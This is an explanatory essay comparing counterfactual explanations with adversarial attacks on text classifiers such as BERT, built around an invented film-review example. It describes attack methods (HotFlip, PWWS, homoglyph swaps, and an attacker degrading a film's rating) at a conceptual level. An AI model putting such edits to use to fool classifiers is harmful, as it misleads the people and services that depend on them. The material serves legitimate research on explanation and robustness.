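# Adversarial attacks in explanation benchmarks for text models: inducing errors versus explaining decisions

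## Two reasons to edit a text until the model changes its answer

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels. Text classifiers filter spam, sort product reviews into positive and negative, and keep advertisements off pornographic web pages. For more than a decade, researchers have made small edits to classifiers' inputs until the label changes, for two reasons. Some want to show people what a decision depended on and call the edited input a counterfactual explanation, while others want to make the model err and call it an adversarial example. The edits often look alike and can even be identical, which complicates measuring how good an explanation is.

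### The model's label and the true label

Most text classifiers score how likely a document is to belong to a class, then compare that score with a threshold to choose a label (Martens and Provost, 2014, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*). The score may come from word counts or from a neural network such as BERT, the 110-million-parameter language model whose decisions McAleese and Keane (2024) set out to explain in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*. Work on newer and larger language models often keeps to two labels as well. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does so and lists this as a limitation, since the findings may not carry over to multiple-choice or open-ended answers.

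A model's decision boundary separates the texts it gives one label from the texts it gives another, so any edit that changes the label moves the text across that boundary. The model learns the boundary from labelled examples in training, and the boundary may lie where no person would have put it.

We therefore need a second notion, the true label, which is the label that competent human readers would give a text, whatever the model's output. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree about them or because they are too unrealistic to judge. A model misclassifies a text when its label differs from the true label. Developers estimate how often this happens by running the model on a test set. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal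 Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, trained a film-review classifier that was right 95.9% of the time. That figure measures accuracy on reviews as people wrote them, and is weak evidence of accuracy on the same reviews with one word changed.

Most of what follows uses one invented example. A classifier labels the one-sentence review "I loved him in this film" positive, and each of three one-word edits changes the label to negative.

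| Edited review | Model's label | True label |
|---|---|---|
| I **hated** him in this film | negative | negative |
| I **cherished** him in this film | negative | positive |
| I loved **her** in this film | negative | positive |

The "hated" edit reverses the meaning, so the model is right to change its answer. "Cherished" is an odd word for a film review, but it is still clearly positive. The "her" edit is also positive and about as likely to appear on a review site as the original, but the model gets it wrong, apparently because the performer is a woman.

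### Why P rather than Q?

The idea behind counterfactual explanation is older than machine learning. Philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton argued that people who ask why something happened usually want a contrastive explanation, one that says why P happened rather than Q. Ross and colleagues give the example of looking in a drawer for a clean pillow case that is not in use. We look there rather than on the bed because a pillow case on the bed is in use, and rather than in the laundry hamper because the ones in the hamper are dirty. The answer is "the drawer" both times, but the explanation depends on the alternative. Human explanations are also selective, mentioning one or two causes and leaving out the rest of the chain. A small edit to an input is both contrastive and selective, more or less by construction.

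Martens and Provost built an early version for documents. Their explanation of a decision is a set of words from the document such that deleting all of them changes the label but deleting only some does not. They applied it to a real problem: advertisers did not want their brands to appear beside objectionable web pages. For one page, the explanation consisted of six words, including "erotic", "adult" and, more surprisingly, "welcome", which fits because adult sites tend to open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Explanations typically contained about a dozen words, from a vocabulary of many thousands.

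But deleting words can leave text that no one would write. Removing "loved" from the film review leaves "I him in this film", which may well flip the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, raised a different objection, that the procedure does not extend easily to adding words or to continuous quantities such as income. They gave the idea a general form. In their standard example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan because their income is £30,000, and would have accepted them at £45,000. The bank only has to state which nearby facts would have changed the outcome. It does not have to describe the inside of its model, which may contain millions of interacting variables that no applicant could follow.

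"Nearby" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed statements about what would have happened by considering the closest possible world in which the "if" clause is true. Wachter and colleagues write that an ideal counterfactual explanation changes the values as little as possible, though they concede that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one. They suggest that an explanation might help an affected person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time.

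In Wachter and colleagues' account, a counterfactual explanation describes what a decision depends on, even if that dependence is foolish. If someone trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn, then "you would not trust him if he were a Leo" is a good explanation of the trust. Wachter and colleagues also examined a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for the changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. When they restricted the race variable to its two real values, the counterfactuals for Black students all changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In the film review, the "her" edit is similar evidence that the model's answer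 depended on the performer's sex.

### Errors on purpose

Adversarial examples began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a tiny change to a photograph can change a good classifier's answer, even though the photograph still shows the same thing. By searching for such changes, they got a well-known image classifier to label a series of photographs "ostrich". The classifier had recognised the originals correctly, and a viewer could hardly see the differences. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images.

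Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes chosen to cause them. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. The adversarial versions had far smaller changes, but the classifiers they were made for got none right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accordingly defined adversarial examples as inputs with small changes, chosen to do the most damage, that lead to a confident wrong answer. One of their digit classifiers mislabelled 89.4% of such inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with a picture that looks like a panda but is labelled as something else.

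Changes to text are harder to hide than slight changes to an image's pixels, because a reader can see every changed word. Attackers on text therefore mostly try to preserve the meaning instead. The "cherished" edit is an example of the kind of change they look for.

Researchers disagree on what makes an example adversarial. Freiesleben requires that the altered input be near the original and that the model misclassify it. A counterfactual, by contrast, must be the nearest input with a different label, whether or not that label is correct. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly departs from Freiesleben and returns to the older criterion of an imperceptible change. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by whether the purpose is to harm the model or to understand it. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations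 for Language Models* (2025) classes both as "example-based explanations" but distinguishes adversarial examples by their barely noticeable changes. Misclassification is the most useful criterion for text, where imperceptible changes are rare and purposes are hard to check. "Adversarial example" here therefore means an input altered so that the model mislabels it, usually while a human reader would keep the original label.

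On that usage "her" is an adversarial example. It is also as good a candidate for a counterfactual explanation as "hated" is.

### One optimisation problem

The overlap is not an accident of wording. Freiesleben writes the problem that both groups solve as

argmin over x′ of d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des)

Here x is the original input, x′ is an edited version, and f is the model, so f(x′) is the model's output for the edited input. The output that the person making the edit wants, such as "negative", is y_des. The function d measures the distance between x and x′, and d′ measures the distance between f(x′) and y_des. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the second distance relative to the first, and "argmin" selects the x′ that makes the total smallest.

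For the film review, let d be the number of words changed, and let d′ be 0 if the model's label is negative and 1 if it is positive. The unedited review has a total of λ, because no words change and the model's label is positive. Each of the three edits has a total of 1, because one word changes and the label becomes negative. If λ is below 1, the best option is to leave the review alone. If λ is above 1, "hated", "cherished" and "her" are all better than the original and tie with one another. The expression doesn't include the true label, so it doesn't distinguish between the three edits.

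Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r to an image x such that f(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label. In practice they minimised the size of r, multiplied by a constant, plus the model's loss for that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Wachter and colleagues minimised the distance from the original data point plus λ times the squared gap between the model's output and the desired one, and raised λ until the gap was small enough. Although these two founding papers had different aims, their methods are the same apart from which term carries the constant. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the version for text, where x is a sentence and the aim is to change as few of its words as possible. Sentences do not vary smoothly as pixel values do, so methods for text need their own ways of searching.

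The two papers do differ in their choice of d. Szegedy and colleagues used a distance that allows minute changes to every pixel at once. Wachter and colleagues preferred one that favours changing only a few variables, because people can take in a short list. For text, the distance could include a penalty for words that seldom occur in film reviews, which would remove "cherished" from the tie but leave "her" in it.

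### Who wants which edit

A developer can use all three edits. "Hated" confirms that the model responds to the verb, "cherished" points to a gap in its vocabulary, and "her" exposes a bias that should be fixed before release. Martens and Provost argue that summary statistics over a test set may not show developers what is wrong, and that they need the reasons for particular decisions to debug and improve a model. In their account, managers need the same explanations to approve the model and answer queries about it, while customers want a justification of the decision they face.

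An actress whose agency ranks its clients by their share of positive reviews would want to know that "I loved her in this film" counts as negative while the same sentence with "him" counts as positive, because that gives her grounds to contest the ranking. The change from "loved" to "cherished" is harder to classify. A critic who had used "cherished" could fairly object that the site had labelled her praise as negative. But the change tells a layperson almost nothing about why "I loved him in this film" was labelled positive, whereas changing "loved" to "hated" makes the reason clear.

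An attacker who wants to lower a film's rating without putting readers off, or to embarrass the company that runs the classifier, needs a positive review that the model labels negative. Either "cherished" or "her" will work, and the attacker has no reason to care which is more informative. "Hated" won't work because it makes the review hostile, so the negative label is correct. Freiesleben draws a similar contrast for loans. An applicant might learn from an explanation that they would have got the loan with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. Someone trying to cheat would rather learn that claiming two extra pets on the form gets the loan approved.

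### How researchers score the edits

Three scores are common in this literature. The flip rate, which some papers call validity, is the share of edited texts to which the model gives a different label, or the target label if there is one. Edit distance measures minimality, usually as the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the length of the original. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is under a language model (the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each word or word fragment, given those before it), and researchers use it as a proxy for fluency or plausibility.

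All three edits to the film review flip the model's label, so each counts as a full success on flip rate. Each changes one word in six (17%), about the average share that the method of Ross and colleagues changed in much longer film reviews. "Cherished" would probably raise perplexity, while "her" would raise it little. On the usual measures, then, an edit that reverses the review's meaning scores about the same as one that exposes a bias, and the unusual synonym scores only slightly worse. However, Wang and colleagues report that some studies take the new label from human annotators or other models, and if the labels came from humans, only "hated" would count as a flip.

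Surveys and benchmarks of explanations differ on whether to include methods built to cause errors. Wang and colleagues exclude adversarial examples from their survey of 66 studies. McAleese and Keane draw much the same distinction between attacks and explanations, but they still score HotFlip, an attack from 2018, alongside methods built to explain. They also point out that many papers on counterfactual explanation for text took their baselines from research on attacks because there was little else to compare against.

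## The case for leaving attacks out

Researchers who leave attacks out of work on explanation give four reasons. Attacks have a different purpose, succeed only if the model gets the answer wrong, hide what they change, and can produce text that nobody would write. All four reflect real differences between the two fields. But each reason would exclude a different set of edits, and none would exclude exactly the edits that attack methods produce.

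### Made to fool, made to explain

The simplest argument for leaving attacks out is that they have a different purpose from explanations. Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, says the main difference is that people make adversarial examples to fool a model and counterfactual examples to explain it. *TIGTEC* (2023), which introduces a way of generating counterfactuals for text, likewise describes attacks as fooling a model "without explanatory purpose". *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2023) compares six ways of generating counterfactuals for spam, fake-news and sentiment classifiers, and leaves out attacks because they are designed to cause errors.

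An edited text doesn't show why someone edited it, though. If an auditor and a saboteur both change "him" to "her" in the film review, they produce the same sentence and the same wrong label. Freiesleben therefore rejects a definition based on purpose. An applicant may study an explanation to learn how to cheat, and an attacker may want realistic examples because they are harder to spot. One search can even serve both purposes. The method in *Counterfactual Training* generates counterfactuals while a model is learning, then reuses the most heavily altered one within a size limit as an adversarial example.

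The argument is stronger when it is based on an attack's method. An attacker can program an attack to try to preserve meaning, for instance by allowing only synonyms as replacements. PWWS, an attack from 2019, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, so it will never replace "loved" with "hated". A benchmark can therefore exclude PWWS without guessing at anyone's motives, because the program cannot make the edit that most people would find most informative.

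That is a fair reason to exclude PWWS as published, but a weak reason to exclude attacks as a class. In *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021) let PWWS use antonyms as well so that they could compare it with their own explanation method, and this made "hated" a possible replacement.

Methods built to explain can also behave like attacks. Growing Net, one of two methods that Delaunay and colleagues introduced, replaces words with their WordNet neighbours, which include both synonyms and antonyms. When several replacements change the label, it returns the text closest in meaning to the original. If the synonym "cherished" and the antonym "hated" both changed the label, Growing Net would probably return the text with "cherished", the replacement an attacker would want.

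Delaunay and colleagues included Polyjuice, a text generator that they say was designed for other uses, such as producing extra training data. In practice, their rule excluded methods designed for attacks without requiring the remaining methods to be designed for explanation.

### Nearest inputs and wrong answers

Freiesleben looks for a difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples that does not depend on anyone's aims. An image classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, because a search could turn a picture of a 3 into a similar picture of a 9, and the classifier would correctly change its answer. But it would have no adversarial examples, because no picture could fool it. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore cannot be the same thing.

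His definitions use the same symbols as the optimisation problem above, where x is the original input, f is the model and d is a distance.

- An *alternative* to x is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An *ε-alternative* is an alternative with d(x′, x) < ε, where ε (epsilon) is a chosen limit greater than zero.
- A *counterfactual* to x is an input c that makes d(c, x) as small as possible, subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).
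- An *adversarial* to x is an ε-alternative that the model misclassifies.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand, and an adversarial example is a depiction of an adversarial. The definitions differ in that only an adversarial requires a wrong answer from the model, and only a counterfactual requires "maximal proximity", Freiesleben's term for when no alternative is closer to the original.

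Closeness matters to an explanation because an unnecessary change looks like a cause. Suppose a loan applicant would succeed with a higher salary alone. If the bank showed her a successful application with both a higher salary and her gender changed to male, she would conclude that being a woman had counted against her. Attackers don't need the closest input, and may even prefer one some way past the decision boundary, since it is often more effective and more likely to fool other models as well. Freiesleben still treats closeness as less important than misclassification, because an input that is only nearly the closest may explain something, whereas an attack must make the model err.

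In Freiesleben's loan example, either better finances or two extra pets would get the loan approved, and which application counts as the counterfactual depends on the choice of distance. Pets do not make anyone a safer borrower, so the model is wrong to accept the application with extra pets, and that application is an adversarial example. But if d counts the fields that change, the pets application changes one field, while the other changes two (salary and outstanding loans). Only the pets application can then be the counterfactual, and the one that Freiesleben offers as an explanation is merely an alternative. A distance that gave enough weight to changes in pets would fix this, but choosing it requires already knowing that pets are irrelevant to credit, which is the same knowledge needed to say that the model is wrong.

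Many text explanations would also fail the closeness condition, so a benchmark that admitted only the nearest edits would exclude explanation methods along with attacks. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) introduced TCE-Search, which looks for the nearest label-changing text by replacing, adding and removing words. On single-sentence film reviews, its edits averaged 0.085 word changes per word of the original. Two established generators, Polyjuice and Tailor, averaged 0.56 and 0.66 on the same reviews, so many of their texts cannot have been the nearest available. TCE-Search does not always find the nearest text either. On Yelp reviews of up to 256 words, MiCE (Ross and colleagues) made smaller edits than TCE-Search (0.27 against 0.56).

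That leaves misclassification. The table below assumes that the model labelled "I loved him in this film" correctly, and groups one-word edits to that sentence by which labels they change.

| | True label changes | True label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label changes | "hated" (model right) | "cherished", "her" (model wrong) |
| Model's label stays the same | "loathed", if the model does not know the word (model wrong) | "adored" (model right) |

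Attackers who try to preserve meaning want edits in the top right cell. Explanation methods search the whole top row, and Freiesleben does not ask them to avoid that cell. He writes that misclassification can even be desirable when people want to contest a decision or find a bug. So his criterion identifies adversarial edits, but it is not a reason to keep them out of a benchmark.

Freiesleben writes that methods for finding counterfactual explanations can also produce adversarial examples, but that using attack methods to find explanations can be problematic. Some attacks step quickly towards the decision boundary without checking that they have found the nearest point across it. Others search on a substitute for the model they are attacking. How an attacker finds a working attack doesn't matter, but an explanation drawn from a substitute may describe the wrong model.

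Applying the criterion also requires true labels, which Freiesleben concedes are expensive or unknown. As a partial substitute, he suggests counting a small change as adversarial if it changes the prediction but affects only features with no causal bearing on the right answer. This test is easy to apply to "her", since the performer's sex does not determine whether a review is favourable. It helps less with "cherished", because the verb does bear on the answer, and someone still has to know what the word means.

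### Changes that readers can see

Robeer and colleagues argue that the reader of an explanation, who may have little technical knowledge, has to see what changed in the text. An attacker wants people to give the altered text the same label as the original, ideally without being able to tell the two apart. Hiding the change, which helps the attacker, would therefore defeat the purpose of an explanation. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024), which is mainly about images, also treats human understandability as a crucial difference between attacks and explanations.

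The argument for leaving attacks out is hard to rebut for images. Two photographs that look identical but get different labels show that a model is fragile, but a viewer cannot learn from them what the model was responding to. Some possible attacks on text have the same problem. If someone replaces the "o" in "loved" with the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it, a critic who asks for an explanation will see two sentences that both look like the one she wrote.

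Whether people notice a change to a whole word depends on what they are shown. The audience of an attack sees only the altered review and may well not notice "cherished". The reader of an explanation sees both versions, perhaps with the new word highlighted, and will almost certainly notice it. Freiesleben makes a similar point in reply to an earlier proposal that explanations display a change while attacks conceal it. He accepts the observation, but says that it concerns how people present an edit and so cannot define what the edit is.

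Robeer and colleagues do not require readers to agree with the model, either. They point out that changing "him" to "her" in a sentiment task may be as easy to perceive as changing "good" to "bad". One of their examples starts from the positive sentence "I loved how the police helped me solve my case". Its realistic counterfactuals include a version with "the men" in place of "the police", which the classifier labels negative, though few readers would. The perceptibility argument therefore excludes the Cyrillic "o" but not "her", even though both make the model wrong.

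Robeer and colleagues' measure of perceptibility fits the argument poorly, because it tracks how much an edit changes the meaning, and readers can notice edits that barely change it. They use a language model to estimate how similar in meaning the original and edited texts are, and subtract that similarity from 1. A pronoun swap would probably score low, although anyone comparing the two sentences would notice it. They acknowledge that a text on an unrelated subject, which would score close to 1, is too far from the original.

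### Text that nobody would write

Gilo and Markovitch make plausibility part of their definition of a counterfactual example. The example must belong to a set of texts from a particular domain, such as film reviews, and the model must give it the target label with more than a chosen level of confidence. The best explanation is the example closest to the original. Gilo and Markovitch write that attacks, unlike explanations, have to preserve the true label. But attacks don't have to produce plausible or understandable text, so Gilo and Markovitch conclude that attacks cannot serve as explanations.

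D matters because a classifier learns from texts that people wrote and has to extrapolate on anything very different. An explanation that relies on a garbled review may be true of the model but useless to a critic who would never write one. Freiesleben also sees a tension between realism and misclassification, because errors are often easier to find at the edge of the natural data or slightly outside it. Delaunay and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving out LIT, a method that deliberately generates documents unlike those in the original data.

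The premise does not fully support the conclusion. A method that is free to produce implausible text may still produce plausible text, and a benchmark can check whether it has. TCE-Search computes each candidate's loss under a language model (the average negative log-probability, from which perplexity is calculated) and discards the candidate if its loss is more than 1.5 times the original's. A benchmark could apply the same filter to the output of an attack.

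The filter is also quite permissive for short texts. Suppose "I loved him in this film" has an average loss of 3 per word. The limit for the edited version is then 4.5, so the total loss over six words can rise by 9. If the other five words stay as predictable as before, the new word can be e⁹, or about 8,000, times less probable than the one it replaces. If "loved" had a probability of 1 in 50, the filter would accept a replacement with a probability of 1 in 400,000. It would probably accept "cherished" in place of "loved", and it should certainly accept "her" in place of "him".

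Gilo and Markovitch also asked people to rate 50 original film reviews and their edited versions on a scale from 1 (not a film review) to 5 (a film review). The originals averaged 3.66 and the edited versions 3.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the edits stayed within the domain, though 50 pairs might be too few to detect a modest loss of plausibility.

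A strict plausibility rule would also remove some methods that are generally counted as explanatory. Delaunay and colleagues ran several methods on the sentence "This is one of Polanski's best films." The word-deletion method of Martens and Provost returned "This is one of" followed by three blanks. CounterfactualGAN, which Robeer and colleagues designed to produce realistic text, returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". Delaunay and colleagues included both methods in their comparison but excluded LIT as unrealistic. Their perplexity measure even ranked CounterfactualGAN as the most plausible of the six methods. Gilo and Markovitch are more consistent, since they treat word deletion as a different kind of explanation, outside the usual definition.

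### What each rule admits

Wang and colleagues set the strictest condition when they define the scope of their survey. They say that attacks alter only the model's prediction, whereas a counterfactual should "ideally" change the human prediction as well. Their formal definition, the text version of the optimisation problem, is looser and does not refer to human readers.

Robeer and colleagues disagree with the stricter version on principle. When they asked people to compare edited texts, they did not ask whether the new labels were correct, because a counterfactual explains how the model behaves, and people may classify the texts differently. The film-review prompt in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also defines a counterfactual explanation without mentioning a true label. It instructs a language model to find a minimal edit that would make the classifier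 answer "positive". The sample reply turns a hostile review into a favourable one, but the instructions would also allow an edit that left it hostile.

Applied to the three edits of the film review, the rules give these results.

| Rule | "hated" | "cherished" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, scope of survey: model's and human label both change | yes | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues, formal definition: smallest edit that gets the target label | yes | yes | yes |
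| Freiesleben, counterfactual: nearest input with a different label | yes | yes | yes |
| Freiesleben, adversarial: close and misclassified | no | yes | yes |
| Gilo and Markovitch: plausible, and gets the target label | yes | probably | yes |
| Robeer and colleagues: visible and realistic | yes | doubtful | yes |

The rules that require the smallest edit allow all three edits because each changes one word. "Hated" fits every definition of an explanation. The most important disagreement is over "her". Wang and colleagues' scope rule classifies it as an attack, while Robeer and colleagues use almost the same edit to illustrate what an explanation may contain.

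The scope rule has another problem when the model's original label is wrong. Suppose the classifier labels "I loved her in this film" negative, and changing "her" to "him" makes the label positive, which is correct. This edit would give the actress in the earlier example strong evidence that the pronoun affected the decision. Freiesleben would not call the edited review adversarial, because the model labels it correctly. But the edit fails the scope rule, because the human label was positive all along.

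When there are only two possible labels and the model misclassifies the original text, the rule oddly allows only edits that the model also misclassifies. This is because changing both the true label and the prediction leaves the model wrong. Misclassified originals are common in some experiments. Delaunay and colleagues drew the texts to be explained from the test set of their sentiment data, where their three kinds of classifier correctly classified about 67%, 72% and 82% of the reviews.

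### How attacks get left out

Wang and colleagues leave attacks outside the scope of their survey. They searched for five phrases, including "counterfactual explanation" and "contrast set", none of which refers to attacks. The search returned more than 200 publications. They kept about 40, followed references and citations from there, and ended with 66 studies.

They do not appear to have checked each method against the human-label condition. Their list includes CounterfactualGAN and TCE-Search, although neither requires the human label to change. It also includes MiCE, although their tables show that only a model judged whether the label had changed. PAWS, a 2019 dataset of sentence pairs made by scrambling words, is on the list too and has "adversaries" in its title. The tables list people as the judges of its validity, so it fits the scope rule better than MiCE does.

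Delaunay and colleagues say they "deliberately omitted adversarial methods" from an experimental comparison, to emphasise the difference in objective. Their other selection rules called for methods that work in any domain and that range from simple word replacement to edits in a neural network's internal representation. They left out one method because it relied on hand-picked vocabulary from economics, and MiCE because it required a lot of computation. Because they state the exclusion of attacks, readers can tell it was a choice and can disagree with it.

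Other comparisons contain no attacks. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, tested three generators on statements from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which a classifier had labelled as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. They sorted existing generators into three families and chose one from each. None of the families consists of attacks, and they do not discuss whether one should. They say only that testing every existing method was not feasible. As in Delaunay and colleagues' study, the comparison was not limited to generators built for explanation. One of the three, PPLM, is a general tool for steering a language model's output, and Dobiczek and colleagues acknowledge that its makers did not design it to produce counterfactuals.

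Gilo and Markovitch argue in their review of related work that attacks cannot explain, and they compare TCE-Search with three generators that have published code, none of which is an attack. Robeer and colleagues object to hidden changes but use two adapted attacks as baselines, and McAleese and Keane also test one. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of ways to interpret language models, discusses counterfactuals and attacks under a single heading. It defines a counterfactual as a targeted change to a text with everything else held equal, and does not mention labels in the definition.

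Leaving out attack methods does not keep attack-like edits out of the results. Dobiczek and colleagues, citing earlier work by Altmeyer, warn that scoring explanations on accuracy or distance leads to "adversarial-looking" ones. Tuning a generator to do well on those scores pushes it toward such explanations, whatever its makers intended.

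## The case for treating both as one problem

Researchers who treat attacks and explanations as one problem first argue that the two are mathematically alike, since both involve finding the smallest edit that changes the model's output. They can add that the search programs share most of their parts and that benchmark builders have practical reasons to include both. The mathematical argument is correct, but it covers only the search for an edit and leaves out the true label, the subject of most of the disagreement.

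### The explanatory divide

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) write both tasks as the optimisation problem given earlier, minimising d(x, x′) subject to the strict condition f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the new label. They hold that the choice of distance does not change the nature of the method. Yet the same computation gives a layperson a clear reason why a loan was refused, while for a photograph it gives a picture that looks unchanged and has an absurd label. They call this difference the "explanatory divide" and ask what could cause it if the mathematics is the same.

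Wachter and colleagues had noticed the resemblance and offered two answers. The first was that research on attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables. Browne and Swift agree that such changes make poor explanations, because people want a few causes. But they point to attacks that visibly alter a single pixel. These produce at least one wrong label for most images, yet the altered pixel doesn't explain the classifier's decision. The second answer was that doctored images are not "possible worlds", because they do not come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying because people see manipulated images all the time, and adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

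Browne and Swift's own answer is that the changed features mean something to people in one case and not in the other. People already reason with quantities such as income, grade-point average and body-mass index. An applicant who learns that her age decided whether she was hired has learned something useful, even if only grounds to reject the decision. The redness of one pixel is not a reason for anything, and the things people look for in a picture are spread over many pixels. Browne and Swift conclude that a better search will not close this gap for a network that reads raw data, and that an explanation would have to refer to meaningful quantities inside the network. In their invented example, an image labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. They did not think anyone had shown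 that networks consistently contain such readable parts.

Browne and Swift treat letters, like pixels, as raw data. Whole words carry meaning, so their account classes most word-level edits as explanations, whoever makes them. This works for the "her" edit in the film review, where the changed feature is the performer's sex and any reader can see what the model responded to. It works less well for the "cherished" edit, where both verbs have clear meanings but the swap explains very little. Meaningful features therefore seem necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

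Those who want to keep attacks and explanations separate can reply that Browne and Swift's optimization problem does not define an adversarial example. Browne and Swift write that the network misclassifies such inputs, but their constraint requires only a different label, while Freiesleben requires a wrong one. They have shown that both tasks use the same search, which is a good reason to try an attack's search to find explanations. They do not argue that all the results of that search explain equally well, and the distinction in their title question depends on some explaining better than others.

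### How close the two answers are

Two methods can have the same aim and still return different edits, so Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared the edits themselves in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They paired explanation methods with attacks that work in a similar way.

The simplest case is a linear model. Suppose a lender adds three times an applicant's income to four times their savings (both in standardised units), subtracts a constant, and accepts anyone who scores at least 0. For an applicant who scores −5, the shortest route to 0 in straight-line distance is to raise income by 0.6 and savings by 0.8, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, takes this step. The method of Wachter and colleagues, given the same distance and a target score of 0, approaches the same point as it puts more weight on reaching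 the target. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two methods return the same answer for certain hyperparameter choices, and they show the same for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. For other choices, they give upper bounds on the gap between the answers. The gap tends to be smaller for applicants already near the decision boundary. These results assume that the model is linear, at least near the input.

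Another of their bounds is easier to state. It concerns C-CHVAE, which produces explanations, and NAE, an attack that looks for natural-looking examples. Both use a generative model, which turns points in a compressed "latent" space into realistic records. Both start from the latent point that corresponds to the original record and search around it until they reach a point whose record gets a different label. If x_C and x_NAE are the records they return, then

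‖x_C − x_NAE‖ ≤ L · (r_C + r_NAE)

The left side is the distance between the two records. The radii r_C and r_NAE are how far from the starting point each method had to search in the latent space. Moving a distance t in that space changes the record by at most L × t, where L is the generative model's Lipschitz constant. The bound follows because the two latent points are at most r_C + r_NAE apart. If L is 2 and the radii are 0.3 and 0.5, the records differ by at most 1.6.

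This is weak evidence that the two problems are related, because the bound is only an upper limit and would hold just as well for two explanation methods, or for any two points at those distances from the start. A companion result is stronger evidence. It shows that C-CHVAE and NAE minimise the same quantity if they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE does not have to hold protected features such as race fixed.

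Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on records of income, bail decisions and credit applications. For each method, they ranked the features by how much it changed them, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. For a neural network trained on the bail data, the average correlation was 0.97 between Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool, and 1.00 between C-CHVAE and NAE. It was lower (0.71) between Wachter and colleagues' method and NAE, which searches in a different way. Methods that used the same technique agreed more closely, even when one was built to explain and the other to attack.

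However, the set-up removed some of the differences that matter to people who treat the two problems as separate. The experiments used straight-line distance throughout, whereas Wachter and colleagues preferred a distance that favours changing few variables. If the lender in the example adds up the absolute changes instead, the best answer leaves income unchanged and raises savings by 1.25. The experiments also allowed every feature to change, including age and race. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not check whether the newly accepted applicants deserved acceptance, so "adversarial" describes their methods and not necessarily the results. They treat the resemblance partly as a worry about explanations, and one of their closing questions is whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are "tricking their own models".

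None of their data was text, and parts of the argument fail for text. An applicant's savings can rise by 0.8, but no word lies eight-tenths of the way from "loved" to "hated". A method that follows the model's gradient (the direction in which its output changes fastest) will therefore usually end up between words and have to pick a real one. The bound on C-CHVAE and NAE also fails, because a generative model that turns latent points into sentences must switch from one word to another somewhere. Two points on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close while their sentences differ by a whole word, so no finite L works.

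Ties are a bigger problem in practice. The linear lender has one nearest acceptable application under straight-line distance, but the film review has at least three nearest edits: "hated", "cherished" and "her". An attack and an explanation method could therefore both solve the problem perfectly and return different reviews. The choice among tied edits then depends on other features of the method, including where it gets its candidate words.

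### Where the new words come from

A model like BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments, so even a six-word review has about 180,000 possible single replacements and more than 13 billion possible pairs of replacements. No method can try all the combinations in a longer text, so methods for inducing errors and methods for explaining decisions both use the classifier's gradients to choose which ones to try.

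HotFlip, the attack that McAleese and Keane tested, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the classifier's output. It then runs a beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising partly edited texts and extends each with another replacement. The search ends when the label changes or there is nothing left to try. HotFlip originally swapped single characters, but McAleese and Keane used a version from the code for CLOSS, an explanation method, that swaps whole tokens (words or fragments of words).

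*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) introduces CLOSS, which, like HotFlip, uses gradients and a beam search and needs full access to the classifier. The main difference is that HotFlip considers every word in the vocabulary, while CLOSS first uses a language model to find words that would fit in each position. The full version of CLOSS begins by adjusting the numbers that represent the text until the classifier favours the target label, much as an attack on an image adjusts pixels. The language model then turns the adjusted numbers into candidate words.

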